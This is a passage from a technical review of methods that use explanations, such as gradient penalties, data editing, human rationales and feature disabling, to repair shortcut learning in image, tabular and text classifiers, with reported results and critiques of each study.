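The penalty affects only the features that someone has marked. The earlier case of identical features can be extended with a third, *x*₃, which is another copy of the shortcut in a part of the image that the person considered relevant. The fit now depends on *w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃. The penalty sets *w*₂ to zero but does not affect the split between *w*₁ and *w*₃, and an ordinary penalty on large weights would make those two weights equal. If the shortcut reversed, the contributions of *x*₁ and *x*₃ would cancel and the model would predict zero. Its attributions would still lie entirely inside the permitted region, so an engineer who checked the repair by looking at the map would approve it.

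This is likely with X-rays because a network can identify the hospital from most parts of an image, as Zech and colleagues found. If the penalty covered only the corners, the network could still use the other parts.

Gradient penalties also have trouble with large changes. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models*, derive a bound on how far a prediction can move when only the background of an image changes, by an amount Δ:

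$$\lVert f(x+\Delta)-f(x)\rVert\le g\,\lVert\Delta\rVert+\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert\Delta\rVert^2$$

Here *g* is the size of the gradient on the background and κ limits how quickly the gradient can change. With *g* = 0 and κ = 0.2, a background change of size 0.1 can move the output by at most 0.001, but one of size 2 could move it by 0.4. Removing a whole tag is a large background change.

### Patches, colours and skin lesions

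Ross and colleagues tested their penalty on handwritten digits with a small grey square in a random corner. The shade of the square revealed the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Without the penalty, the network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. When the squares were marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, the level of a network trained on normal digits.

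The paper also describes a method for engineers who do not know which feature to mark. It trains a model, marks the features with the largest gradients, trains a second model that avoids those features, and repeats. One extra round was enough to stop the model relying on the grey squares, although the models from the last round began to use them again. Somebody still has to decide which model relies on sound features.

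A grey square in the corner is easy to penalise because it never overlaps the digit. Rieger and colleagues tried a harder case in which each digit had its own colour in training and the colours were inverted in the test. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so no region can be marked as irrelevant. They used contextual decomposition, which splits the output of every layer into a part β from a chosen group of features and a part γ from everything else. At the last layer the two parts add up to the class score, and the penalty is the distance between β and the value a person wants, usually zero. For the coloured digits, they penalised the contribution of single pixels, which carry colour but no shape.

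| Test accuracy | No penalty | Ross penalty | Expected gradients penalty | Contextual decomposition penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grey squares | 60.1% | 99.0% | 97.8% | 97.2% |
| Inverted colours | 0.2% | 0.2% | 10.0% | 31.0% |

Random guessing gives 10% accuracy, so only contextual decomposition helped with colour, and its accuracy of 31% is still poor. Rieger and colleagues acknowledge that converting the images to black and white would have solved the problem completely.

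Their most realistic test used 21,654 photographs of skin lesions. About half the benign lesions had a brightly coloured patch next to them, but none of the malignant ones did. An automatic routine found the patches by colour, so nobody had to mark them by hand.

| Training | AUC, test images without patches | AUC, all test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.87 | 0.93 |
| Ordinary, leaving out images with patches | 0.88 | 0.93 |
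| Ross penalty | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| Contextual decomposition penalty | 0.89 | 0.94 |

The contextual decomposition penalty scored only 0.01 higher than the much simpler repair of leaving out the affected images. The Ross penalty did serious harm, perhaps partly because it needs so much memory that Rieger and colleagues had to train with small batches and could not try many settings. Contextual decomposition avoids this memory problem because it does not require the gradient of a gradient. None of these figures covers the most dangerous case, a malignant lesion with a patch beside it, because the collection contained too few such images to test.

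### Changing the data instead

*Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar, 2021) presents SPIRE, a method that edits the training images. SPIRE needs an outline of every object, which the photograph collection COCO provides. A network trained on COCO found 86.6% of tennis rackets when a person was in the picture and 41.2% when nobody was. To find such shortcuts, SPIRE hides one kind of object and counts how often the prediction changes. Hiding the people changed the prediction for tennis rackets 63% of the time. A saliency map for one of these images made the network appear to ignore the person.

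The repair makes the two objects independent in the training data. Suppose that, of 200 training pictures, 90 show a racket and a person, 10 only a racket, 10 only a person, and 90 neither. SPIRE creates 80 more racket-only pictures, half by erasing people from pictures with both and half by pasting rackets into pictures with neither. It does the same for person-only pictures, so every group ends up with 90. Using both kinds of edit matters because an erased object leaves a grey box. If every picture with a grey box contained a racket, the network could learn the box as a new shortcut.

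Plumb and colleagues tested the repaired models on unedited photographs. In the full COCO data, SPIRE found 29 pairs of objects, out of about 2,700, in which hiding one object changed the prediction for the other at least 40% of the time. After the repair, average precision rose from 46.2% to 47.3% on data where the shortcuts were no longer useful, and fell from 64.1% to 63.7% on the original data. It also rose on two collections not used in training, which show objects in unusual settings (from 38.9% to 41.3% and from 20.3% to 20.7%). These gains are small, but repairing a single strong shortcut gave a much larger one. For a model that told runways from streets partly by the presence of aeroplanes, average precision without the shortcut's help rose from 48.9% to 83.2%, while precision on the original data fell by 2.2 points.

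In a controlled comparison with five earlier methods, including the Ross and contextual decomposition penalties, SPIRE improved accuracy the most. Of the earlier methods, only the two that also edited the data substantially narrowed the accuracy gap between pictures with and without the shortcut. A correlation does not always produce a shortcut. For 5 of the 13 pairs of objects Plumb and colleagues tried, the network hardly relied on the second object even when the two almost always appeared together.

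### Better maps and better predictions on X-rays

If shortcuts cause the failures and saliency maps reveal them, a repair that moves the map to the right place should also improve predictions on shifted data. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, set out to confirm this and found that it often did not hold. They compared five ways of using a mask that shows where the relevant part of each image is:

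- Masked training shuffles the pixels outside the mask, so the network never sees a normal background.
- ActDiff shows the network both versions of each image and penalises the difference between its internal activations.
- Adversarial training, as used here, adds a second network that tries to tell the activations for masked and full images apart, and trains the first network to prevent this.
- GradMask penalises gradients outside the mask, using the difference between the two class scores.
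- The Ross penalty does the same with the log probabilities.

The ActDiff loss is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\bigl\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}})-o(x)\bigr\rVert_2$$

where *o*(*x*) is the activation of a late layer for image *x*. It involves no attribution, but it encourages the same behaviour, because a network that ignores the background will produce nearly the same activations for both versions.

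To score a map, Viviano and colleagues selected as many of its strongest pixels as there were pixels in the mask. They then divided the number of pixels in both regions by the number in at least one of them. If the mask has 100 pixels and 50 of the map's 100 strongest pixels fall inside it, the score is 50/150, or 0.33.

The first experiments used artificial images that contained one or two crosses. A box in one bottom corner indicated the right answer in training and the wrong answer in the test. The ordinary network learned to rely on the box and had a test AUC of 0. Masked training, ActDiff and adversarial training solved the task. GradMask and the Ross penalty prevented the network from relying on the box, but training was unstable and never reached the best performance. Across all the trained networks, better overlap went with a higher AUC, as expected.

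Real X-rays gave a different result. In one task, networks had to recognise an enlarged heart in images from a Spanish collection and from the NIH. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from the Spanish collection, and in the test 90% came from the NIH. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the image. The other task was to recognise pneumonia, and the masks were boxes around the signs of disease. Technicians can take a chest X-ray from the front or from the back, and 90% of the pneumonia cases had one view in training and the other in the test. Viviano and colleagues also ran both tasks without the correlation between disease and collection or view. The table gives the average test AUC over ten runs.

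| Method | Heart, site correlation | Heart, no correlation | Pneumonia, view correlation | Pneumonia, no correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.70 | 0.93 | 0.20 | 0.76 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Adversarial training | 0.68 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.75 |
| Ross penalty | 0.57 | 0.93 | 0.21 | 0.75 |

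On the heart images, ActDiff and GradMask both improved the AUC and raised the overlap for integrated gradients from 0.33 to 0.58 and 0.50, respectively. Masked training had the best AUC but an overlap of only 0.38, and its maps highlighted the shoulders more than before. On the pneumonia images, improvements in AUC and overlap did not go together. ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 while the overlap fell from 0.05 to 0.02. GradMask had one of the best overlaps, 0.08, but its AUC was no better than guessing.

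Several methods also reduced performance when there was no shortcut to remove. On pneumonia images without the correlation, masked training reduced the AUC from 0.76 to 0.50, and ActDiff reduced it to 0.60. An engineer who applied such a method after a false alarm could therefore make a sound model much worse.

Viviano and colleagues doubt whether saliency maps can diagnose poor generalisation. The pneumonia result is a clear counterexample to the idea that a better model must have a better map, but the overlap scores were very low throughout. Even the ordinary network trained without the correlation reached only 0.10, so a fall from 0.05 to 0.02 may mean little.

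For the Ross penalty, the best λ found was 0.0001, the lowest value allowed, in both tasks with a correlation, so the scores of 0.57 and 0.21 come from networks trained with almost no penalty. For ActDiff, Viviano and colleagues later allowed much smaller values. On the pneumonia images with the correlation, the best λ was then about 10⁻¹², and the AUC was 0.71, slightly higher than before. They suspect that the penalty is unusually strong on these images. But a weight that small can hardly have affected training, so much of the rise from 0.20 may come from something else, such as a learning rate almost 600 times lower than in ordinary training.

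The main results also depended on information that an engineer often lacks, because Viviano and colleagues chose the settings on validation images in which the correlation was already reversed. When they repeated the experiment with validation images that had the same correlation as the training data, and set λ to 1, masked training still raised the score on the heart images from 0.64 to 0.78, and GradMask raised it to 0.74. No method reached 0.5 on the pneumonia images. They recommend choosing λ on data from a different source, such as another hospital.

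They acknowledge that they tested small samples with very strong shifts, all in medicine, and that methods without masks might show a closer link between maps and performance. Their methods don't prevent a network from using a shortcut inside the mask. A network can also learn a filter inside the mask that responds to similar patterns outside it, which may explain why the repaired networks still highlighted the background.

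### Does the gain come from the explanation?

A penalty can improve a model on shifted data just by making the training data harder to fit. Experimenters can test for this by training with deliberately wrong explanations, as Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) did in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* with models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone, for example answering "yellow" whenever asked about the colour of a banana. The test set, VQA-CPv2, has a different mix of answers from the training set, so these guesses fail. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the model to be more sensitive to the image regions that people consider important.

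| Regions used in training | HINT | SCR |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Chosen by people | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Regions that people consider irrelevant | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, changed in every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Using human judgement to choose the regions gave no clear benefit. The differences between relevant, irrelevant and random regions were not statistically significant, and models trained with them were right and wrong on mostly the same questions. Shrestha and colleagues then dropped the regions and added a term that always pushed the scores of all answers towards zero. With this term applied to just 1% of the data, the model reached 48.9%.

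Training accuracy fell under all these methods; with HINT, for example, it fell from 84.0% to 73.9%. Shrestha and colleagues infer that the models lost information about which answers were common in training. On a test set with the same mix of answers as the training data, accuracy fell from 64.4% to 61.3%. According to the explanations, models trained with the human regions relied on a relevant part of the picture more often, but for at most 30% of their correct answers.

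EGAT, an adversarial training method from Chen and colleagues, provides newer and more favourable evidence. It trains a model on images with tiny changes chosen to mislead it, and penalises changes in the saliency map as well as in the prediction. It also pulls the map towards a guide and trains on blends of two images from the same class. Chen and colleagues trained each model on one of four photograph collections and tested it on the other three. Across all 12 combinations, accuracy averaged 65.9% with EGAT and 61.5% with ordinary training. EGAT had the best average rank of the six methods compared, but the ranking is uncertain because two of the other methods have exactly the same accuracy in both directions between several pairs of collections, which looks like a copying error.

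By default, the guide is not a human rationale but a greyscale copy of the image. Chen and colleagues also tried other guides, and the results suggest that the guide matters. The table gives the average accuracy on the three other collections after training on Caltech101. (The paper's caption names a different training collection, but the figures match those for Caltech101.)

| Method | Accuracy on the other collections |
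|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 36.9% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide with heavy noise | 38.4% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide | 41.3% |
| Penalty on all input gradients, no guide | 43.0% |
| EGAT, greyscale guide, SmoothGrad maps | 45.1% |
| EGAT, guide labelled by people | 47.5% |

Human guides improved results by 6.2 points over greyscale ones, the opposite of what Shrestha and colleagues found. But a uniform penalty on gradients, which doesn't require deciding what is relevant, also beat the greyscale guide. Changing the kind of map added 3.8 points without any human labels. Chen and colleagues did not test a guide that marked random regions, and they tested EGAT with individual parts removed only on unshifted data. It is therefore unclear how much of the average gain on shifted data comes from the guide.

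### Repairs that use no explanations

An engineer who knows the shortcut can also repair a model without computing any explanation. Take a model that detects smiles and relies on a watermark. Its training images fall into four groups, smiling or not and with or without a bold watermark. Group-robust training, or Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

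$$\min_\theta\;\max_g\;\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i\in g}\ell\bigl(f_\theta(x_i),y_i\bigr)$$

where *n_g* is the number of images in group *g*. A large network can satisfy this by memorising the few images in a small group, so the method needs strong regularisation. Last-layer retraining, or DFR (deep feature reweighting), keeps the network's internal features and retrains only the final layer on equal numbers of images from every group.

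*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* compared both with three explanation-based methods. Two of these, P-ClArC and RR-ClArC, use the direction in the network's activations that represents the shortcut, as in concept activation. P-ClArC removes that direction, and RR-ClArC penalises the network's sensitivity to it. The third, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), edits each image until the prediction changes, and an expert then judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, CFKD adds the edited image to the training data with its original label.

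The researchers used each method to repair the same faulty networks on nine datasets. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four groups, so relying on the shortcut gives no advantage. The last column shows the only dataset whose shortcut nobody had strengthened. The shortcut there is the size of an ovarian follicle, which predicts its stage of growth.

| Repair | Average of nine datasets | Follicles |
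|---|---|---|
| None | 64.7% | 72.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 68.8% | 82.7% |
| Group-robust training | 71.3% | 79.2% |
| P-ClArC | 75.2% | 76.6% |
| RR-ClArC | 78.9% | 79.8% |
| CFKD | 84.1% | 83.9% |

The explanation-based methods did clearly better on average, but the test conditions put the other two methods at a disadvantage. In eight of the datasets, each of the smallest groups had only 8 training images and 2 validation images. Last-layer retraining works best on images that the network has not seen, and here it had to reuse 32 training images. On the follicles, where it had 372 images, it came within about a point of CFKD. The expert in CFKD was a network trained on data without the shortcut, so CFKD also benefited from information that the other methods did not have. One of the study's two researchers helped develop CFKD.

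All the methods except CFKD require knowing which images contain the shortcut. The researchers tried to identify these images by clustering heat maps with SpRAy, but could not get usable groups for four of the nine datasets. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a few images cannot represent the variety within a small group, and that each further shortcut divides the groups again. *ShortcutProbe* (2025) points out that group labels also miss subtle shortcuts, such as reliance on certain pixels. An explanation may therefore be most useful for identifying the shortcut, even if the engineer then repairs the model another way.

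### Dropping columns from tables

There is much less evidence on repairing tabular models, and the available experiments did not begin with a SHAP review. Ross and colleagues joined measurements of iris flowers to medical records of breast tumours, so that four flower columns also predicted the label. Their network averaged 92% accuracy on test data, but only 81% when they removed the flower measurements from the test rows. When they penalised attributions to those columns, accuracy was almost the same with and without them. They did not compare this with training on only the other 30 columns, which would have been the obvious repair.

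Rieger and colleagues give an example in which other columns act as proxies for the removed one. They trained networks on COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime, and measured how often each network wrongly flagged people who did not reoffend.

| Model | Accuracy | Black defendants wrongly flagged | White defendants wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All columns | 67.8% | 47% | 22% |
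| Race column removed | 68.5% | 44% | 23% |
| Penalty that increases the importance of race | 68.8% | 39% | 20% |

Removing the race column narrowed the gap only from 25 to 21 percentage points, because other columns, such as age, are distributed differently in the two groups. Giving race more importance narrowed the gap to 19 points and lowered both error rates. With five runs per model, the differences between the repairs are uncertain. But an engineer who deleted race after seeing it in a SHAP chart would no longer see it there, even though most of the disparity remained. The lender's engineer can check for the same problem before retraining by testing how well the remaining columns predict the broker code.

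## Repairing text classifiers with human rationales

Deleting a suspect word from a text classifier's data has the same weakness as dropping a column, because other words may carry the same information. Developers can instead use human rationales, the words people mark as reasons for a label, in an explanation penalty. The penalties for image models mostly lowered the importance of regions marked as irrelevant, but the usual text version also raises the importance of the words in the rationale.

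### How a classifier learns from marked words

A rationale for a sentence is a list of ones and zeros, with a one for each word that supports the label. A person creates an instance-level rationale by reading the sentence and marking those words. For a word-list rationale, the developer writes or borrows a single list of words, such as those that express an opinion, and software marks them wherever they occur.

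Suppose the sentence is "The plot is dull" and the rationale marks only "dull". The model's attributions for the four words are 0.1, 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. One way to measure the mismatch is the mean absolute error between the attributions *r̂_t* and the rationale *r_t*:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\lvert \hat r_t-r_t\rvert$$

Here it is (0.1 + 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.7)/4 = 0.375. Another criterion, order loss, only requires every marked word to score higher than every unmarked one:

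$$\sum_{t:\,r_t=1}\Bigl[\min\Bigl(\frac{\hat r_t}{\max_{j:\,r_j=0}\hat r_j}-1,\;0\Bigr)\Bigr]^2$$

This gives (0.3/0.6 − 1)² = 0.25. If the score of "plot" fell to 0.2, the order loss would be zero, but the mean absolute error would still be 0.275, and training on it would keep raising the score of "dull" towards 1.

Training has to recompute the attributions at every step, so developers avoid slow methods such as SHAP. One fast option is input times gradient, which multiplies each word's numerical representation by the gradient. Another is to use attention weights as the word scores. In networks like BERT, each layer rebuilds the representation at every word position as a weighted mixture of the positions in the layer below. The scores are the top layer's weights at the position from which the classifier takes its answer. A third option is to train an additional network to produce the scores.

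### ER-TEST: small changes on held-out data, larger ones elsewhere

Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *ER-TEST*, compared these three kinds of attribution and six matching criteria. They trained sentiment classifiers on SST, a collection of sentences from film reviews. They also trained classifiers for natural language inference, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then tested the models in three ways beyond the usual held-out data:

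- Unseen datasets contain the same task from another source, such as restaurant reviews from Yelp.
- Contrast sets contain test examples that people have edited slightly to change their meaning. A model gets credit only if it classifies the original and all its edited versions correctly.
- Functional tests use sentences made from templates to check one skill at a time, such as handling negation or typing errors.

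The table gives some of the results on unseen datasets, measured by accuracy for sentiment and F1 for inference. "Movies" is a collection of full-length film reviews.

| Attribution and criterion | SST (held-out) | Yelp | Movies | Inference, held-out | Inference, unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.2 | 92.1 | 89.8 | 76.2 | 46.2 |
| Input times gradient, mean absolute error | 94.1 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 78.8 | 52.4 |
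| Attention, mean absolute error | 93.9 | 94.8 | 96.2 | 76.9 | 50.3 |
| Input times gradient, order loss | 94.4 | 88.0 | 84.5 | 79.1 | 55.3 |
| Extra network, cross-entropy | 94.1 | 83.6 | 74.7 | 69.1 | 40.9 |

On SST, all 18 combinations scored between 93.8% and 94.9%. On Movies they ranged from 74.7% to 96.7%, so an engineer with only SST could not have told the helpful penalties from the harmful ones. The best criterion also depended on the task. Order loss with input times gradient was the best of the 18 for unseen inference data but made the sentiment classifier worse on Yelp and Movies.

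On the sentiment contrast set, the share of examples that the model got right in every version rose from 73.9% to 81.5% with input times gradient and mean absolute error. For inference, it rose only from 16.8% to 17.5%. In the functional tests, input times gradient lowered the failure rate, the extra network raised it, and attention had mixed results.

Joshi and colleagues averaged each figure over only three training runs, and on Movies the runs without a penalty had a standard deviation of 6.8 points. Two runs at about 94% and one at 82% would produce the reported average and spread, so the large gain on Movies could depend on one bad run without the penalty.

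### Word lists

For the word-list version, Joshi and colleagues combined two published lists into about 170,000 words and phrases that express sentiment. At least one of these appeared in 93% of the SST training sentences. With input times gradient and mean absolute error, accuracy on Movies was 95.8%, compared with 95.5% for rationales marked sentence by sentence. The score on the contrast set was 83.5%, compared with 81.5%. A general list may suit unseen data because words like "dull" mean much the same in restaurant reviews as in film reviews. The lists did worse on the functional tests, where only one of the six word-list models had a lower average failure rate than the model without a penalty.

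A list can also name words that the model should not use. Hate-speech classifiers often flag harmless posts just because they mention a group, for example with the word "Muslim" or "gay". Joshi and colleagues marked such words as unimportant and all other words as important, then trained on posts from a white-supremacist forum. They measured bias as

$$\sum_z\bigl\lvert \text{FPR}_z-\text{FPR}_{\text{overall}}\bigr\rvert$$

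where FPR is the share of harmless posts that the model flags and *z* is a group word. On held-out posts, the bias was 1.11 without a penalty and 0.56 with order loss. But with each of the other four criteria tested, it rose, to between 1.39 and 2.18, and the same happened on two unseen datasets. One likely reason is that those criteria ask for a high score on every ordinary word, even "the", while order loss only asks the model to rank the group words lowest. So a penalty that targets the right fault can still make it worse.

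### How many rationales, and how much time?

Joshi and colleagues also marked only part of the SST training data, choosing the sentences either at random or with a rule. The most successful rule was to choose sentences in which every word had a low attribution from an ordinary model.

| Share of sentences marked | Random: Yelp | Random: Movies | Rule: Yelp | Rule: Movies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 93.4 | 92.4 | 94.3 | 96.5 |
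| 15% | 90.8 | 86.2 | 94.0 | 95.3 |
| 50% | 91.9 | 89.8 | 92.7 | 93.5 |

The scores were 92.1 and 89.8 without any rationales, and 94.6 and 95.5 with all of them. Marking 5% of the sentences, about 350, produced most of the gain when the rule chose them, but marking half the data at random did no better than marking nothing. If the gain came from teaching the model which words matter, more rationales should have helped more. Some of this pattern could be due to chance, because there were only three runs.

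The comparison with ordinary labelling started from 1,000 labelled sentences. Online workers took an average of 110 seconds to mark the words in a sentence whose label they knew, and 141 seconds to label a new sentence. On average, 30 minutes of marking (16 rationales) improved the model about as much as 24 hours of labelling (about 615 new labels).

That ratio probably overstates the advantage of rationales. Small batches of new labels lowered accuracy, perhaps because, as Joshi and colleagues suggest, the new workers judged sentences differently from the original ones. And 141 seconds is a long time to decide whether one sentence is positive, so practised annotators could produce many more labels in a day. Rationales also added little as the budget grew. After 48 hours, the score on the contrast set was 77.1% with new labels and 73.4% with rationales, up from 71.8% with neither. It is also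 surprising that marking 16 sentences in 1,000 could change which words a model relies on.

### Does the classifier rely on the marked words?

Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, tested whether the penalty makes a model rely more on the marked words. They trained on the same SST sentences with mean absolute error, but ran each setting 15 times. They compared the rationales both with the attributions that the penalty had guided and with attributions from other methods, which should also change if the model really relies more on the marked words.

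Agreement here is the probability, in per cent, that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. DecompX, one of the methods the penalty was not applied to, splits the representation at each position into contributions from the input words and tracks those contributions through the whole network. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers.

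| Training | F1, SST test | F1, Movies | Agreement, guided method | Agreement, DecompX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 94.4 | 91.0 | – | 58.5 |
| Attention | 94.3 | 93.1 | 35.6 → 78.6 | 58.4 |
| Attention rollout | 94.1 | 92.7 | 27.9 → 28.7 | 58.6 |
| Input times gradient | 94.1 | 91.1 | 50.7 → 53.8 | 58.0 |
| Attention, strict | 94.5 | 90.6 | 35.6 → 87.6 | 57.6 |
| Attention rollout, strict | 91.1 | 89.6 | 27.9 → 89.1 | 76.9 |
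| Input times gradient, strict | 91.6 | 75.8 | 50.7 → 81.5 | 61.3 |

With the ordinary attention penalty, F1 on Movies rose by 2.1 points and the attention weights matched the rationales much better. Agreement with the rationales did not change for DecompX, and of the other methods, only ALTI showed a modest increase, from 59.0 to 64.5. An engineer who looked only at F1 and the attention weights would miss this and conclude that the model now relied on the right words.

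The gains were also smaller than in ER-TEST. With input times gradient, the improvement on Movies was 0.1 points over 15 runs, compared with 5.7 points over three runs in ER-TEST. One study reports F1 and the other accuracy, but half the Movies reviews are positive, so the two measures should be close.

### Satisfying the penalty in the top layer

The attention penalty covers only the top layer, and by then the lower layers have already mixed the words together. Suppose a classifier has learned the planted "movie" shortcut, and the input contains "movie" and "dull", of which a person has marked only "dull". In a lower layer, the position of "movie" keeps its own content, but the position of "dull" takes 70% of its content from "movie" and 30% from "dull". In the top layer, all the attention goes to the position of "dull". The penalty is zero, but tracing the content back to the words gives

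$$(0,\;1)\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.7&0.3\end{pmatrix}=(0.7,\;0.3)$$

so 70% of what the classifier uses still comes from "movie". Attention rollout does this multiplication through every layer, with an allowance for the content that each position passes on unchanged.

The layer-by-layer results support this account. Ferreira and colleagues found that the attention penalty improved agreement in the top layer but not in the layers below. A rollout penalty is harder to satisfy by changing only the top layer, because changing rollout requires changes throughout the network. With the usual weighting of the two losses, training did little to reduce the rollout penalty, and the explanation loss stayed at twice the lowest value the network could reach.

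To force a change, they turned the penalty into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal L_{\text{task}}(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal L_{\text{expl}}(\theta)\le b$$

For the "strict" rows in the table, they set *b* close to the explanation loss of a network trained on the rationales alone, with no labels. Strict attention guidance still left DecompX's agreement unchanged. Strict rollout guidance raised it to 76.9, so the model did rely more on the marked words, but F1 fell on SST and on every unseen dataset. With strict input times gradient guidance, F1 on Movies fell to 75.8 and varied widely between runs.

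The penalty that most clearly improved results on shifted data barely changed which words the model relied on, while the strict penalties that did change this made results worse. This is strong evidence against the usual explanation of the gains, but it does not prove that relying on sensible words is harmful. The strict penalties were extreme, and a moderate change might help. The SST rationales are imperfect because researchers derived them from ratings of individual phrases instead of asking people to justify each label. Ferreira and colleagues tested only one pretrained network on one task, and DecompX only estimates what the network uses.

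### Fewer bad training runs

Ferreira and colleagues suggest that the penalty helps partly because training produces a poor model less often. With attention guidance, the standard deviation on Movies fell from 4.4 to 2.4 points. Fewer poor runs can raise the average even if the good runs don't improve. For example, if four runs in five score 94 and the fifth scores 80, the average is 91.2. If only one run in ten scores 80 and the rest still score 94, the average is 92.6.

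This matters because an engineer releases one model, not an average of several runs. If an ordinary run happens to be good, the penalty may add nothing. An engineer could also train several ordinary models and keep the best, but would need labelled shifted data to identify it. Neither F1 on SST nor agreement with the rationales predicted which runs would do well on Movies, even when agreement was measured on the shifted reviews.

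Marking random words might prevent bad runs just as well, as random image regions did for Shrestha and colleagues. Neither ER-TEST nor the main comparison by Ferreira and colleagues includes this control.

### Results on other tasks and models

*Learning from Sufficient Rationales* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2025) tested an attention penalty on four networks and 14 versions of six datasets. Averaged over three runs, the penalty improved F1 on 6 of the 14 tasks for BERT, 7 for Pythia, 8 for ModernBERT and 6 for GPT-Neo. Of these improvements, 83% were consistent between runs for BERT, 43% for Pythia, 25% for ModernBERT and none for GPT-Neo.

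The clearest gain on shifted data was in detecting whether a sentence contains an argument about a given topic. The penalty raised BERT's F1 by a factor of 1.14 on new topics and 1.01 on topics seen in training. Pythia and GPT-Neo did not benefit in either case, so an engineer cannot assume that a repair that worked on BERT will work on another network.

Kamp and colleagues also looked for a way to predict when rationales would help. They used sufficiency, which compares the model's probability for the correct label on the full sentence *x* with its probability when it receives only the marked words *r*:

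$$\text{sufficiency}=p(y\mid x)-p(y\mid r)$$

If the full sentence gives 0.70 and the marked words alone give 0.90, the result is −0.20, because the remaining words lowered the score. Low values should mean the rationale is informative and worth learning from. Across the six datasets, the correlation between this value and the benefit for BERT was negative, as expected (−0.49), but far from significant (p = 0.33), and the other networks showed little or no relation.

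For individual sentences, high sufficiency values often accompanied correct predictions, the opposite of what Kamp and colleagues expected. The formula makes this likely, since a value of 0.6 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 when shown the full sentence. Sufficiency therefore does not help an engineer decide whether to pay for rationales.

Another approach makes the classifier and the word selection depend on each other. In *REFER*, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) train a second network to select a fixed share of the words. The loss favors words that match the human rationale, are enough for the classifier to predict the label, and lower that label's probability when removed. This ties the selected words more closely to the prediction than a penalty on top-layer attention does. *REFER* reports better accuracy on both held-out and shifted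 data.

Two studies from 2026 apply rationales to hate speech, and both report results on data from the same source as the training data. In *Training-Time Explainability for Multilingual Hate Speech Detection*, Qureshi, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers on English posts and on posts that mix Hindi and English. The penalties raised F1 by 0 to 2 points. On the English posts, the attention penalty and the LIME penalty both raised it from 0.82 to 0.84. Despite the equal gain, the attention scores overlapped with the human rationales by 0.33 to 0.38, and the LIME scores by only 0.09 to 0.11. However, each model's overlap was measured with a different attribution method.

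In *Mitigating Demographic Disparities in Explanation-Human Alignment via Rationale Regularization*, Talukdar, Sarwat and Rusert (2026) train a network to predict the marked words as a second task instead of penalising attributions. Another component discourages the network from encoding which group a post targets. They measure how well the marked words agree with attributions from integrated gradients and SHAP. Training did not guide either set of attributions, so this is a better check than a guided score. Agreement rose and differed less between target groups. Macro-F1 was 6.8 points higher than for BERT, but some of that difference may come from starting with RoBERTa, which also beat BERT without the additions.

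### Disabling features by hand

Instead of adding a penalty and hoping that training removes the fault, an engineer can switch off part of the network. Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020), in *FIND*, did this with small convolutional networks, which scan a text for patterns of two to four words. Each network had 30 internal features, and the procedure was as follows:

1. For each feature, draw a word cloud of the training phrases that activate it most.
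2. Ask ten online workers which class the cloud fits, if any.
3. Disable the feature if the majority's answer differs from the class that the network uses it for.
4. Retrain the final layer on the original data and leave the earlier layers unchanged.

In the modified final layer,

$$p=\operatorname{softmax}\bigl((W\odot Q)f+b\bigr)$$

Here *f* contains the features, *W* contains their weights, and *b* contains a constant for each class. *Q* contains ones, except for a column of zeros for each disabled feature, and ⊙ multiplies matching entries. A disabled feature cannot affect the answer, which is a firmer guarantee than a penalty gives. But the final layer is retrained on data in which the shortcut still works, so it can put more weight on any remaining feature that detects the shortcut.

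The main test on shifted data used the online posts about Christianity and atheism from the LIME experiments. Many of the word clouds for atheism contained names that happened to be common in those posts, such as Keith and Schneider. The workers' answers led to an average of 14 of the 30 features being disabled. Macro-F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on held-out posts but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages about the same subjects. Successfully repairing a shortcut should produce this result, and the cause is easier to believe than in the SST experiments because people could name the faulty pattern.

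The gains were smaller where the data had no obvious shortcut. For a sentiment classifier trained on clothing reviews, the answers led to six features being disabled, including one for phrases like "my 3 year old", which were common in positive reviews. Average macro-F1 on three other review collections improved only slightly, since most of the original features were already relevant.

The workers' judgement did not always help. One classifier told surgeons from nurses by their biographies and relied partly on gender. Disabling about 11 features reduced the gap in false negative rates between men and women from 0.338 to 0.149. But in a classifier for abusive language, disabling 12 features increased the gender bias. Many of the remaining features combined abuse with words for women, and the workers had kept them because they detected abuse. When one annotator disabled every feature that involved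 gender, 18 on average, the bias fell on most measures, but macro-F1 dropped by 4% on held-out data.

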